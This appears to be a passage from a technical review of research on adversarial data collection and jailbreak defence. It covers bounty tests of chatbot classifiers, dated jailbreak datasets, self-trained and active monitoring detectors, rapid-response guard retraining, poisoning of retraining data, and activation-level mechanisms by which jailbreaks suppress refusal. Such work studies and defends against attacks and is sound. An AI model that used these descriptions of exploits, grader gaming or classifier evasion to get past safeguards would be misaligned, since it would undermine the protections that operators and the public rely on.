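A single trial can't show what happens as attackers and developers keep responding to each other. The longest experiment on this still appears to be the 20 rounds of NLI attacks that Wallace and colleagues ran on ten paragraphs. One group attacked an unchanging model, another attacked a retrained one, and a third wrote hypotheses about the same paragraphs without any model.

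Both attacked models started as the same RoBERTa-Large, trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER. Each group had between 104 and 121 workers and wrote 11,000 hypotheses. Three other people labelled each hypothesis, and the researchers kept it if all three agreed. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and the researchers kept it if four of the five agreed. About 7,000 hypotheses per group remained.

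#### Fooling the models

The fooling rate fell only against the retrained model. Because new people attacked both models at the same time, with the same paragraphs and incentives, this drop is much better evidence of robustness to new attacks than a higher score on old attacks.

The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of training on attacks. No group attacked a model retrained on ordinary hypotheses about the ten paragraphs, so extra training on those paragraphs could explain some of the fall. By the end, the model had been trained on roughly 700 examples about each one. The paper also doesn't report whether workers were randomly assigned to groups.

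The experiment also gives some evidence that people changed their approach. The hypotheses written against the retrained model became grammatically more complex over the rounds, while those from the other two groups did not. This measure includes unsuccessful attempts, so selecting for successes can't explain the trend.

#### Learning from the attacks

To compare the three sets of hypotheses as training data, Wallace and colleagues needed a test that didn't favour any of them. Three of the researchers and five others who work on NLI wrote 1,000 new examples about the ten paragraphs, without feedback from a model. The team removed 21 examples that crowd workers couldn't label reliably.

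For the first four rounds, models trained on the ordinary hypotheses scored highest. After that, their accuracy levelled off and the models trained on attacks overtook them. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the retrained target reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. The model trained on attacks against the unchanging target scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%.

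A researcher who stopped after three or four rounds would therefore have recommended ordinary data. Accuracy kept improving well past the three rounds for which Shirali and colleagues' theory guarantees progress, but it was levelling off by round 20.

The comparison used equal numbers of hypotheses, not equal budgets. Each attack cost about twice as much as an ordinary example because workers took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues still considered attacks better value in the long run, because adding many more ordinary examples helped little.

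Some of the advantage seems to depend on the type of model. When the researchers trained ALBERT on each of the same three datasets, it scored 83.1% after training on ordinary data and 85.8% after training on the attacks on the retrained RoBERTa, about half the gain that RoBERTa got from those attacks.

The benefit also didn't extend to other texts. Twenty rounds of attacks had made the model better at judging new hypotheses about ten familiar paragraphs, but all three final models scored about the same as the starting model on MNLI and on HANS, the set of subject–object swaps on which McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT had scored differently.

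### Randomising how people write the training data

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, did use random assignment, on a much larger scale. They randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One tried to fool a BERT model, one tried to fool an ELECTRA model (a different design), and one wrote questions without a model. All groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Writers earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

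The researchers then trained several models on equally large samples from each group. The table shows the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that were exactly right. The first two test sets contain attacks recorded in an earlier project. The other two are ordinary datasets, one about news articles and one built from web search results.

| Training questions | Attacks on RoBERTa | Attacks on BERT | News | Web search |
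|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written without a model | 12.8 | 20.0 | 44.0 | 24.9 |
| Written to fool BERT, successes only | 21.9 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 15.3 |
| Written to fool BERT, random sample | 21.3 | 31.3 | 39.5 | 17.0 |

Training on attacks helped against other people's attacks but made the model worse at ordinary questions from other sources. Similarly, BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on attacks. One exception to the overall pattern was DROP, a dataset that often requires arithmetic and whose writers had also been trying to fool a model.

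The last two rows help show whether failed attacks are useful for training, a question left open by the experiments on imitated attacks, where most of the imitated examples had failed to fool their target. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, training on a random sample of attempts helped about as much against recorded attacks as training on a sample of successes, and it helped more on the ordinary datasets. Trying to fool a model apparently changes what people write in a way that helps training, whether or not they succeed. The random sample included some successes, so this isn't a comparison of successes with failures alone.

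Nobody attacked the models trained in this study. Random assignment shows that the way people wrote the training questions caused the differences in scores, but the scores come from recorded questions. The study also covers only one round. Wallace and colleagues ran their experiment partly to test whether more rounds would remove the disadvantage on tests that nobody had written to fool a model. On their ten paragraphs, more rounds did remove it, but only after the fourth round.

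### Old and new classifiers facing the same messages

Another way to make a fair comparison is to show every new attempt to both models. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues did this with classifiers for offensive messages in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019). They started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and retrained it after each of three rounds of attacks. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original classifier and the newest one. Workers could earn up to five points, with two tries at each.

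In a fourth round, workers replied to a conversation instead of writing a single message. The target was still the classifier for single messages.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Replies in a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| Messages the original classifier let through | 74% | 76% | 83% | 95% |
| Messages the newest classifier let through | – | 32% | 19% | 78% |

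In the second round, the retrained classifier let through less than half as many messages as the original, and in the third round less than a quarter as many. Differences in skill between workers can't explain this, because both classifiers judged the same messages. The original caught almost nothing that the newer classifier missed, so workers were mainly looking for ways past the newer one, which if anything biases the comparison against it.

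But the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on attacks in particular, since any more offensive messages might have helped. As a control, Dinan and colleagues asked other workers for offensive messages without giving them a classifier to beat. They then tested models on the recorded attacks from round 3. A model trained on the 1,000 attacks from round 1 had an F1 score of 32.1 out of 100 for the offensive label, while a model trained on 1,000 ordinary offensive messages scored 12.3. Tripling the number of these ordinary messages raised the score only to 13.7.

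None of these three models was a target in round 3, though the model trained on round 1 was closely related to one that was. This is some of the clearest evidence that robustness carries over in a fixed task, but the test contained only 100 attacks, and the attackers themselves decided whether their messages were offensive.

The classifier lost most of its progress when the attacks moved to conversation. A remark can be harmless alone but insulting as a reply, and a classifier built to judge single messages isn't equipped to detect that. The two figures for this round are inconsistent. If 78% of messages got past the classifier, two tries per point should have produced an average score well above 2.89, which implies a success rate of about 35% per message. Either rate is much higher than in the third round. Three rounds of training on attacks had prepared the classifier for more attacks in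 single messages, but not for attacks in conversation.

### Paid attacks on successive chatbot defences

The tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers involved far more effort and higher stakes than any of these studies. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a chatbot guarded by an early version of the classifiers, and 183 took an active part. The task was to find one method that made the chatbot answer ten questions related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The maximum reward was $15,000 per report.

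A language model graded the answers against those of a model without safeguards, and an answer counted if it was at least half as detailed. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six.

The early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result doesn't show how well a usable filter would have done. The test also had no comparison group, and its grading was imperfect. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful attackers had mostly exploited the scoring rules instead of defeating the classifiers. Independent human checks should catch this kind of grading error.

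*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports paid attacks on four later systems, all of which refused less than 0.1% of ordinary traffic. An attack counted as a serious success if it drew answers to more than five of eight questions at the half-detail standard.

| System | Queries from attackers | Serious successes | Successes per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
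|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The rate fell by almost three quarters from the first system to the last, but those two systems had only 14 successes between them. If they had been equally easy to break, there would still have been about a 15% chance that the last system had at most one of the 14. Detecting a halving of the first system's rate with 80% power would take about 2.5 million queries per system, even if all queries were independent.

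The conditions also changed between the tests. The classifiers protected different Claude models. For the last two systems, the company raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers practice questions with grading criteria, and made queries free instead of deducting them from a limited credit. Some of these changes probably made attacks easier to find. But free queries may have led people to send more, which lowers the success rate per query without making the system any safer.

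The number of queries is a poor measure of effort here. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production version, averaging more than 100 queries per hour, so many of the queries can't have been carefully written. Cunningham and colleagues also counted only queries from users whom the classifiers had refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who weren't really attacking, so the count depends on the classifier being tested.

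The one person who found a serious weakness in the production version needed 30 hours, about the same as the 33-hour average for the two-stage version. But these figures exclude the time spent by people who failed. Dividing all the hours by the number of successes, as Ziegler and colleagues did, gives 1,736 hours per success for the production version. Total hours for the other three systems would allow a fairer comparison.

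Even a clear improvement wouldn't have measured carry-over, because the main change from the first system to the second was what the classifier could read. The developers used their existing input classifier to judge the whole exchange, without training it specially for that role. Later versions used newer base models and a different architecture. To test whether training on past attacks helps, the company would have to build two versions of the same system, train only one of them on those attacks, and randomly assign bounty hunters to the two versions.

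The choice of attackers would still matter. No one in the bounty programme found an attack that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in detail. Experts outside the programme found universal attacks on it, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

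## Testing on dated attacks against deployed chatbots

Outside bounty programmes, nobody organises attacks on chatbots into rounds. People post jailbreaks that have worked (prompts meant to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules) on websites and forums, and others copy them. Companies keep updating their chatbots in response, but nobody records which version of which model each person attacked.

If every attack carries the date on which it appeared, developers can use dates instead of rounds to backtest a detector. The backtest shows how quickly the detector's performance degrades under drift, the change of a distribution over time. Undated collections don't allow this. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that a single snapshot can't exhibit drift, however one splits it.

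People wrote the dated jailbreaks to get past the chatbot, usually before the detector under test existed. Unlike the attacks in ANLI, these jailbreaks weren't selected for defeating the model being tested, so the selection that pushed RoBERTa below chance doesn't lower the detector's scores.

### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They restricted themselves to universal jailbreaks that people had written and that fit into one message. Such a prompt has two parts: an exploit, which is reusable text meant to disable the safety rules, and a payload, which is the particular harmful request. The data come from three sources:

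- JailbreakChat was a website where people posted exploits and voted on them. The researchers recovered 76 exploits and their vote counts from 188 archived copies of the site, and generated about 3,000 attacks from them.
- JailbreakHub is a collection of prompts from Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. Its labels were too unreliable for training a detector, so the researchers relabelled the prompts, largely by hand, and kept about 900.
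- WildChat contains logs of real conversations with a chatbot, and supplied the harmless prompts. The researchers found and relabelled 54 jailbreaks among them.

Most of the exploits came without a payload, so the researchers gave each attack a different harmful request.

The JailbreakChat archive records votes, not how often people used an exploit. Piet and colleagues therefore simulated ten attacks a day. Half of the simulated attackers are novices, who pick an exploit in proportion to its net votes $v_i$ (upvotes minus downvotes). The other half are experienced and follow trends, so they pick in proportion to how fast its votes are rising, $\dot v_i$. The probability that an attack uses exploit $i$ is then

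$$P(i)=\frac12\,\frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}+\frac12\,\frac{\dot v_i}{\sum_j \dot v_j} ,$$

with negative values counted as zero. An exploit enters the simulation on the day its votes peaked, which the researchers treat as the moment it went viral.

### How fast a detector ages

The detector was the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, trained to tell jailbreaks from harmless prompts. When it was trained only on data from the first month, its false-negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. The table gives the average over the whole period, at a threshold where the detector flags 0.1% of harmless prompts.

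| Training after the first month | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4.2% |
| Weekly, with human labels for every new prompt | 0.3% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 0.3% |

About 3,500 of the attacks fall after the first month, so the detector that wasn't retrained missed around 150 of them and the retrained ones around 10. The miss rate without retraining is uncertain by about 2 percentage points, judging by ten repeated runs, but the improvement is too large to be noise.

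Surprisingly, the detector in the last row did as well with no human labels after the first month as it would have if people had labelled every prompt.

### Why self-training needs slow drift

Self-training means training a model on its own labels. Each week, the current detector labels all the new prompts. The developers add these prompts to the training data, treating the labels as correct. They then train a new detector on all the data so far and use it the following week.

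This can work because a new jailbreak usually shares some features with older ones. The detector recognises the jailbreak by those features, and retraining then teaches the detector the unfamiliar ones, which may help it recognise the next jailbreak.

Attacks can be represented as points on a line, with the detector recognising any attack within one unit of those it has learned. If attacks move 0.8 units a week, the detector recognises each week's attacks and learns them in time for the next. After ten weeks, the attacks are eight units from where they started and the detector has missed none. A detector that never retrained would have missed every attack from the second week on.

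If the attacks jump by 1.5 units in one week, the detector labels them harmless, and retraining on its own labels makes it more confident in that mistake. Human labels would limit the damage to a week, but with self-training the detector may keep missing these attacks indefinitely.

The chain breaks easily in Piet and colleagues' other experiments. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed by a detector that is retrained weekly and flags 1% of harmless prompts.

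| Detector | Human labels at the start | Never retrained | Human labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | One month | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | One week | 2.0% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| TinyLlama, a third of the size | One month | 6.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama, training only an added output layer | One month | 3.6% | 0.1% | 4.4% |

Retraining on human labels worked in every case. Self-training, which uses the detector's own labels, matched it only for the full-sized model with a month of labelled data, and in two cases did slightly worse than no retraining. Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of half a point mean little, but the gap between the two methods is clear in the last three rows.

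To save computing power, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of the new prompts that the detector classified with the least confidence. The detector then missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, about as many as without retraining.

Self-training would probably be harder on a real service, where jailbreaks are rarer. They make up about a sixth of this dataset, so a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts produces about one false "jailbreak" label for every 200 correct ones. The 54 jailbreaks in the WildChat sample were only about 0.3% of its prompts. At that rate, the same detector would be wrong about roughly a quarter of the prompts it labels as jailbreaks, and the next detector would learn from those errors. (The true share may have been higher, because the researchers checked only prompts that had drawn a harmful response from a test model.)

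### Judging a prompt by its effect

To catch attacks that look nothing like earlier ones, Piet and colleagues built a second system, active monitoring. It ignores how a prompt is worded and tests whether it works as a jailbreak:

1. **Filter.** An automatic moderation tool checks the chatbot's response. The system examines a prompt further only if the response was harmful.
2. **Separate.** A language model splits the prompt into the suspected exploit and its payload. It did this correctly in 95% of test cases.
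3. **Swap.** The system replaces the payload with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and submits the results to a small language model.
4. **Count.** If the responses contain at least five different types of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

Counting types of harm, rather than harmful responses, avoids counting repeated answers to the same request as separate successes. A long prompt can lead the model to ignore the new payload and answer the original request ten times, which would produce ten harmful responses but only one type of harm.

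Active monitoring needs no training data on jailbreaks, and its performance stayed constant over the ten months. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful response and 81.5% of all jailbreaks. The self-trained detector caught 99.8% of all jailbreaks at the same rate.

This time, active monitoring did better than the self-trained detector on two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from the dataset. Of the attacks that drew harmful responses, active monitoring caught 79% of one kind and 51% of the other, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. The prompts were variations on only 24 originals for the first kind and 32 for the second, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

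Active monitoring can't prevent the first harmful answer, because it starts only after the chatbot has given one. It also misses jailbreaks tailored to a single request, and it would presumably miss an exploit that works on the deployed chatbot but not on the small model used for testing. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest it mainly as a way to flag new attacks for human analysts, who could add them to the detector's training data.

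They report that 57% of the jailbreaks the self-trained detector missed drew a harmful response, and that active monitoring could catch 75% of those. These percentages are based on very few attacks. A miss rate of 0.2% amounts to about seven attacks, and four out of seven is 57%, so the 75% is probably three out of four.

### Do jailbreaks really evolve slowly?

Piet and colleagues conclude that universal jailbreaks evolve slowly enough for self-training to work. Their simulation produces some of that slowness itself.

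About three quarters of the attacks come from a set of 76 exploits. The simulation never selected two of these, and the other 74 appear about 40 times each on average. Many of the "future" attacks therefore combine a new payload with an exploit that the detector has already trained on. A popular older exploit also keeps its votes, and so its share of the attacks, unless enough people later vote it down.

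The exploits also never change. Real users shorten, combine and rewrite them, but in the JailbreakChat part of the data, only each exploit's share varies, and new exploits occasionally appear. This is close to the common-tactics reading of a shared process, with each exploit as a tactic. The simulation assumes this form of carry-over, so its results can't be evidence for it.

Repetition also makes the untouched detector's decline hard to interpret. Its 5.5% miss rate in the last month corresponds to about 20 missed attacks. If one new exploit made up 5% of that month's attacks and the detector missed it every time, that exploit would account for nearly all of the misses. The detector would then have failed suddenly on one exploit, even though its average over all attacks declined gently.

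Because attackers reuse exploits, the self-trained detector's low number of misses is one argument for slow drift. If the detector had failed to recognise a popular exploit, it would have labelled it harmless and probably kept missing it. An exploit with an average number of uses would then have added about 40 misses, but the detector missed only around 10 attacks in total. So it probably recognised most popular exploits soon after they appeared, though it could still have missed many rare ones.

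But the popular exploits may not have been new to the detector. It was built on Llama 3.2, a 2024 model trained on web text that may well have included jailbreaks posted in 2023. This could give it an advantage that no detector had at the time. The researchers also joined many exploits and payloads with a short connecting phrase, which might help a detector recognise attacks whose exploits have nothing else in common.

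Finally, Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. Attackers who do adapt to a defence succeed much more often than static tests suggest. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that real prompt injections replayed unchanged worked on at most 4% of tasks, but repeated revision raised this to between 31% and 95%, depending on the target model.

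### Scoring only what is new

The dataset is public, so anyone could test the conclusion without collecting more attacks. The main change would be to score only exploits that first appeared after the detector's training data ended:

1. Group all attacks by exploit, ignoring the payload. Rewritten versions of an exploit belong in the same group.
2. Record the date on which each group first appears in either source of jailbreaks.
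3. For the detector trained on the first month, score only groups that appear later. For the retrained detectors, score each group in its first week, before they could have learned from it.
4. Give every group the same weight, however popular it was.
5. Score the groups again one, two and four weeks later, to see whether retraining corrects the early misses.
6. Repeat the test with a base model whose own training data end before March 2023.

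If jailbreaks evolve slowly, the detectors should miss few exploits even in an exploit's first week, whereas they should miss many at first if repetition explains the good results. In that case, training on human labels would correct those misses within a week or so, while self-training would leave many of them uncorrected.

The published averages are consistent with either outcome. If exploits in their first week make up 2% of all attacks, a detector that misses 15% of them and none of the others would still have an overall miss rate of 0.3%.

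The answer would be imprecise, because precision depends more on the number of exploits than on the number of attacks. If 50 groups of attacks appeared after the first month and the detector recognised all of them, its true miss rate on new exploits could still be as high as about 6%. The 900 prompts from JailbreakHub would help, but how much depends on how many use different exploits.

Malware researchers have made this kind of comparison. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a detector trained on three months of data kept an AUC of at least 0.9986 in every later month. But it caught only 70% to 96% of the malware from families it had never seen, compared with 97% to 99% for known families. The unseen families grew from 1.3% to 18% of a month's malware, so the lower detection rate applied to a growing share of it.

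A popularity-weighted score is still worth reporting alongside the score on new exploits, because real attackers reuse old ones.

### Later measurements of real traffic

Studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to disagree about how fast attacks change, mostly because they measure different things.

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) gathered over 2 million conversations and measured features such as vocabulary, predictability and readability in a sample of about 104,000. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed roughly constant in WildChat, the only dataset whose dates covered a long enough period to show change.

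This fits slow drift but is weak evidence for it. Two jailbreaks can be equally complex and have nothing else in common, so a detector might catch one and miss the other. Creo and colleagues also count any conversation with toxic messages from both sides as a successful jailbreak, even if the user never tried to get around a safety rule.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the opposite picture. It describes a detector that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. Between April and June 2026, the company found 15 new kinds of threat that required retraining. The researchers studied six of them and retrained the detector after each one, so carry-over can be measured. The table shows F1 scores for harmful prompts. It omits the first threat because no round came before it.

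| New threat, in order of appearance | Original detector | After training on earlier threats | After training on this threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Jailbreaks using role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Jailbreaks using mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

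Training on earlier threats raised the score on the next one by 3 to 11 points, about 7 on average. Training on the new threat itself added another 36 points on average, so the robustness that carried over was far too little to replace retraining.

The comparison probably understates carry-over, because the company learned of each threat when it got past the version of the detector then in use. Three of the five threats are new topics rather than new ways of disguising a request, so they provide little evidence of how jailbreaks evolve. The study comes from the vendor, which chose threats that current detectors struggle with.

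These results conflict with Piet and colleagues' less than they seem to, because Ming and colleagues count kinds of threat, while Piet and colleagues count attacks weighted by popularity. Fifteen new threats in about two months is a lot for a security team, but if each makes up a tiny share of traffic, a detector could miss all of them and still catch nearly every attack. Neither study reports how often a detector misses a jailbreak the first time someone uses it.

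Harmless prompts also change over time, which affects false alarms. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared language models across 192 real shifts between periods, user groups and regions, and found large drops in performance even when users' prompts had changed only moderately. Such changes can also alter the false alarm rate of a frozen threshold. In the malware study, a threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.62% in one month. The 0.1% false alarm rate in Piet and colleagues' results may therefore be hard to maintain in practice.

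Chen and colleagues collected data that could support a better test. The data include more than 32,000 web pages with real prompt injections that a deployed browser agent encountered between September 2025 and September 2026, each with its date. Developers could train a detector on the first few months and score it only on injections that first appeared later. But a page could be included only if an existing classifier or a list of suspicious text patterns had flagged it. The data therefore lack attacks unusual enough to escape both, so a test on these pages would probably make drift look slower than it is.

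## Defending against kinds of attack not yet seen

A detector can perform well on new versions of familiar attacks and still miss attacks that work differently. Training it on imitations of past attacks is unlikely to help much with the attacks it misses, since the imitations are also versions of familiar ones.

Developers can instead search for new kinds of attack before anyone uses them, respond quickly to the first examples of a new kind, or train the chatbot to withstand an effect that many attacks have on its internal activations. Each approach relies on a guess about what future attacks will be like.

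| Approach | What it assumes about future attacks | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Search in advance | A person or program can think of them before attackers do | Real attacks belong to kinds that the search never produced |
| Respond to first examples | Someone notices them early, later ones resemble the first, and the damage before the fix is bearable | Variants keep getting through after retraining, or serious damage happens first |
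| Defend against a shared effect | They change the model's activations in the same way as known attacks | Attacks succeed without producing that change |

A new kind of attack can involve a new type of harm, such as threats or insults, or a new way of disguising a request. Robustness to new disguises is weak evidence of robustness to new types of harm, so a team needs to know which one a study tested.

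### Searching for new kinds of attack

*Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (Lal, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a program can turn known toxic comments into a different type of toxic comment that a classifier misses. The team included Sinha and Balashankar, who had also worked on imitating past attacks.

The target was Perspective, a free online toxicity classifier. The starting comments came from a collection of forum posts labelled with five types of harm. For each type in turn, the researchers picked 25 toxic comments that did not contain it and had several programs rewrite them. They used two measures:

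- Adversarial success is the share of rewritten comments that Perspective fails to flag as toxic.
- Dimensional diversity is the share that contain the held-out type of harm, as judged by a large language model, PaLM 2.

A comment counts as a discovery only if it meets both criteria. The table shows the percentage of comments that did so for each of three methods. One method replaces words with synonyms. Another, Polyjuice, uses a small language model to make predefined types of edits, such as adding a negation. The third, Discover-Adapt, has a large language model list types of toxicity found on forums and then rewrite the comment to fit one of them.

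| Held-out type | Synonyms | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a group's identity | 0.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Insults | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| Obscenity | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Threats | 0.0 | 5.4 | 2.6 |

The best results were only about 5%. Perspective misclassified 35% to 49% of Polyjuice's comments, but most of them stayed within the types of harm Polyjuice started from.

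A rate of 5% could still be useful, because comments are easy to generate. When identity attacks were held out, about 22% of Discover-Adapt's comments fooled Perspective. Someone who read only those comments would find that nearly one in four was an identity attack.

The true rate may be lower, though. Each result is based on samples of 50 comments, so 5% means two or three comments. PaLM 2 also got 14% to 24% of its judgements wrong on a balanced test. It put 10% to 34% of the synonym-edited comments in the held-out type. Many of these were probably errors, because swapping synonyms can rarely change a comment's type, for example from an insult to a threat. The measure of success also assumes that a rewritten comment is still toxic, which is doubtful for some, such as one where the only change was replacing a swear word with "insane".

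The held-out types were missing from the starting comments, but PaLM 2 had already learned about them elsewhere, and nobody retrained Perspective without them. The experiment therefore tests whether a program can produce types that its examples don't include, which is easier than anticipating an attack that nobody has described. Human testers have come closer to doing that, for example by finding two broad families of attack that got past Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers.

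### Responding to the first examples

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, start from the assumption that new jailbreaks will get through, and measure how much a defence can learn from the first few. Their most successful method retrains a guard, a language model that screens prompts before the chatbot answers:

1. **Notice.** A monitor identifies a successful jailbreak after the chatbot has responded.
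2. **Multiply.** A language model writes similar prompts for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per jailbreak strategy.
3. **Retrain.** Developers train the guard on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones.
4. **Recalibrate.** They set the threshold so that the system refuses as many harmless prompts as before.

The researchers tested this with six jailbreak strategies and three chatbots. After the guard had trained on one real example of each strategy and imitations of that example, the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell by 99.6%. It fell by 93.6% for modified versions of the strategies, which might, for instance, use a different code to disguise the request.

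The guard had trained on an example of every strategy behind the modified versions, which Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution". The results are good evidence that developers can repair a known weakness quickly, but they don't show that the repair helps against a new kind of attack. The benchmark is public, so anyone could check this by training the guard on five strategies and testing it on the sixth.

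The modified versions were also fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

#### Why the imitations matter

When the researchers repeated the observed example instead of imitating it, 12% of attacks still succeeded, averaged over the original and modified strategies. With 1,000 imitation attempts per strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the imitations helped less, and not consistently.

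Defending by imitation is easier here than in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, because people are already using the attack it copies. But copying an attack narrowly isn't enough. In another of the methods, a language model wrote search patterns that match the text of known jailbreaks. The patterns worked well against the original strategies but much worse against the modified ones.

The retrained guard refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. But the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the guard may raise more false alarms on prompts from other sources. A quick fix therefore needs both ordinary harmless examples and ones that look like the attack. Otherwise, the guard may start blocking harmless prompts that resemble the attack, as Akhi's detector did.

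#### Response times in practice

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a similar process for Claude. The company can often fix a weakness in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. Attacks that reveal a fundamental flaw may require a new type of defence, which takes weeks to months. The company finds out about new attacks through a bug bounty programme, outside firms that watch forums and black markets, and slower but more powerful classifiers that check conversations afterwards.

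Whether ten days is fast enough depends on how much harm an attacker can do in that time. Anthropic expects that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A fix within days could interrupt such a project. The company says its protection is weaker when an attacker needs only a little help. AI agents that can make payments are also difficult to protect this way, because a single successful attack may empty an account.

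Retraining on whatever attackers send also creates a new weakness. According to *Rapid Poison* (2026), attackers can get misleading examples into the retraining data and so make the guard block harmless prompts or let jailbreaks through.

### Defending against a shared effect inside the model

Jailbreaks that look very different may still affect the model in the same way. If so, a defence against that effect could work on jailbreaks nobody has written yet.

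As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Write $h(x)$ for one layer's activations at the end of prompt $x$. The refusal feature is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests:

$$r=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}}h(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}}h(x) .$$

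Activations are like positions on a map. If harmful requests are mostly in the north and harmless ones in the south, the refusal feature points north, and the model tends to refuse requests that lie far enough north.

#### Training without the refusal feature

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compared harmful requests with jailbroken versions of the same requests. On the three models they tested, all four kinds of attack moved the activations in the direction opposite to the refusal feature. When the researchers reset the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks almost stopped working.

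Their defence simulates this effect during training. For some harmful requests, it removes the refusal feature from the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. The model then has to rely on other signs of harm, such as whether a request lies in the east or west of the map. Training changes the activations, so the method recomputes the feature every four steps. It also trains on harmless requests with helpful answers, so the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. After training, the model runs normally.

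The training uses no jailbreaks, so every attack in the test is of a kind left out of training. The table compares this method with ordinary refusal training, which uses the same requests but leaves the feature in place. It gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Original models | Ordinary refusal training | Training without the refusal feature |
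|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 8 | 6 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 35 | 11 | 7 |
| Prompts that a language model keeps revising | 46 | 34 | 14 |
| Strings of characters found by automatic search | 51 | 47 | 14 |

The method does best against the automated attacks in the last two rows, which search for weaknesses in the model they are attacking. Ordinary refusal training barely helps against the strings of characters. But it accounts for most of the improvement against human-written jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks were also a fixed set, not written to target the new model.

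The method barely reduced the model's general abilities, and it needed far less computation than methods that search for attacks during training. Some attacks still worked, often by getting the model to use another language or very informal English. Yu and colleagues had calculated the refusal feature from requests unlike these, and they recommend using more varied requests.

#### One jailbreak's vector against another's

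Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for a shared effect in a different way. For each type of jailbreak, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", which is the average change in the model's activations from adding the jailbreak to a harmful request. They then subtracted one type's vector from the activations while the model processed successful jailbreaks of that type and other types.

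On the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, each vector reduced the success rate from 100% to between 0% and 14%. Random vectors of the same length only reduced it to between 57% and 71%, so simply disturbing the model can't explain most of the effect.

Part of the shared effect seems to be that jailbreaks make a request appear less harmful to the model. Removing this component from the vectors made them much weaker on three of the four models, where average jailbreak success rates rose to between 30% and 48%, but made almost no difference on the fourth. The jailbreaks that most reduced the appearance of harm also weren't the most successful. Ball and colleagues conclude that this mechanism is important but not the only one.

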